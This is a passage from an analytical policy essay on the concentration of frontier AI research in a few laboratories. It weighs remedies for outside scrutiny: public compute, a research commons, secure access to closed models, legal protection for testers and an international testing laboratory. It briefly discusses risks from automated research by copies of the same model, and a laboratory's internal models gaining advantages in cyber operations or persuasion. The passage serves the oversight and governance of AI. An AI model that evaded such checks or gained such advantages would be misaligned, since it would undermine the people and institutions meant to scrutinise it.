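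Supporters of concentration also argue that spreading the best methods would help more developers join the race. McCandlish removed evidence from METR's report for this reason. The strength of this argument depends on who would receive the methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods of the past decade produced gains mainly in large models, so a university that learned a laboratory's training methods still couldn't build a rival to Claude. Meta or a large Chinese developer might come much closer. The argument is therefore a good reason not to publish the latest training methods to everyone, but it does little to justify denying universities more chips or the chance to test closed models.

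IFP makes a similar distinction. It favours more openness about the general science of AI, which it thinks the leading American and Chinese developers mostly know already. It also wants tighter export controls on chips and better protection for model weights, because a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks.

Critics of concentration worry more about the laboratories themselves. Konwinski, whose Laude Institute organised the San Francisco meeting that Heath attended, makes this case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. The people in charge may be thoughtful, he writes, but "good intentions are not a governance system". He cites Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, and thinks the company's real mistake was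 to assume it had the right to make that decision.

Automation could give these companies more power. IFP warns that if a laboratory's internal models pulled further ahead of those on sale, the laboratory could gain a large economic advantage, or a more specific one in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative. Chan and colleagues raise the more ordinary danger that, if research needs far fewer people, a handful could decide to develop something dangerous with few colleagues in a position to object.

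But more builders wouldn't necessarily restrain the existing ones. A university with its own frontier model can't stop Anthropic from misusing its model, whereas a court or regulator might. Someone who fears private power can therefore prefer a few laboratories under strict law to many under weak law without contradiction. Current law is weak, however, as the $1 million penalty suggests.

Concentration may also narrow the research. Konwinski expects researchers with less money to find designs and safety methods that the large laboratories overlook. Many agents are copies of the same model, and Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that without varied input their choices of task converge. If a few laboratories leave more of their research to copies of a few models, the whole field could drift towards the same ideas. Agents do let the laboratories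 try far more ideas than any university can, but ten ideas from the same model may be less varied than ten from different research groups. There is little direct evidence either way.

Konwinski argues for independent critics on the grounds that safety depends on correcting errors, and says medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions. Aviation is a good example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. Accident investigators have legal powers to examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, but they don't build airliners. By the same reasoning, critics of AI laboratories need access and a secure income more than they need a frontier model of their own. Critics can't be entirely separate from builders, though, because someone who has never trained a large model may not know where to look for problems.

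### Remedies for building and for checking

Some proposals to widen access would mostly help outsiders build AI, while others would mostly help them check it.

| Remedy | Help with checking | Help with building | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Good for open models and published code | Modest | Legislators |
| Research commons | Good if laboratories share their models | Potentially large | Funders and laboratories |
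| Secure access to closed models | Very good | Little | Laboratories, unless the law requires it |
| Legal protection for testers | Good for models on sale | Very little | Legislators |
| International laboratory | Depends on its purpose | Potentially very large | Major governments |

#### Public compute

SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be based within the University of California if possible. A group of 14 academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts is to report on the cluster's cost and rules for users by January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and it covers planning the cluster but not building it.

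Using public money to match even one per cent of the compute that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 would be very expensive for a university system. That share is about 9,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $200–240 million to run for a year at $2.55 to $3 an hour each.

The same $200 million would go much further on checking results. It would pay for roughly 10,000 replications as large as the main part of Anthropic's August alignment study, at about $19,000 each before grading fees. There aren't 10,000 such studies to repeat, and the shortage of published code and available models would limit this work long before the money ran out.

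#### A research commons

Konwinski proposes an open research organisation with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, leading researchers, and public and charitable funding. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. At the rental prices above, a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would cost more than $2 billion a year, not counting the salaries needed to attract people from industry.

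His essay doesn't set a budget or explain who would decide which results are too dangerous to publish. The second question is especially important for research on self-improving AI, where the same discovery could help both a safety team and a competitor. The commons would also need laboratories to share their closed models, which they might refuse to share with an organisation trying to compete with them.

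If the commons reached the frontier, it would have its own model to promote and would be a less independent judge of other developers' models. A smaller version that trained medium-sized models and studied everyone else's would avoid most of this conflict. It could also give future evaluators training experience that they can now get almost only inside companies.

#### Secure access and legal protection

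Secure access would let researchers run experiments on a closed model without being able to copy it. They could use the laboratory's own computers, much as an Illinois auditor may have to read documents on site. Of the five remedies, only this one applies directly to an unreleased model while the company is using it. It would give researchers little help in building self-improving AI, provided that they can't use the laboratory's agents for their own projects. Because the California and Illinois laws don't count such access as deployment, a laboratory can offer it without having to publish a report.

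The main weakness is that the laboratory can choose friendly researchers or end the arrangement. A public body could be a steadier alternative. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI, the American government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year and allow it to place its own staff inside frontier companies. IFP had earlier suggested 184 employees. CAISI would still need legal powers to insist on entry.

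People who test commercially available models risk having the company close their accounts or sue them. A law could protect testers who act in good faith, avoid harming others and tell the developer about a flaw before publishing it. This would cost very little, but the rules would have to be precise because criminals could also claim to be researchers.

SB 53's new protections cover employees but not outside testers. The employees must assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and must reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. A researcher on another team who only notices that AI is doing much more of the work would struggle to meet these conditions.

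#### A shared international laboratory

Governments could set up a joint laboratory to train frontier models, or one to test them. A joint training laboratory that replaced the national ones would end the race between its members but put the technology under single management. If the national laboratories kept operating, it would be one more competitor. It would also have to employ people from rival countries alongside AI research agents that have access to its most sensitive code.

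Joint testing is a more realistic first step. Countries have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement to limit automated research, so each would need a way to check what the others' chips were doing. IFP recommends shared testbeds for hardware that could do this, a fully verifiable demonstration data centre, and talks with China on preparing verification measures. It thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies without new technology, but that limiting only American companies could put them behind their Chinese competitors.
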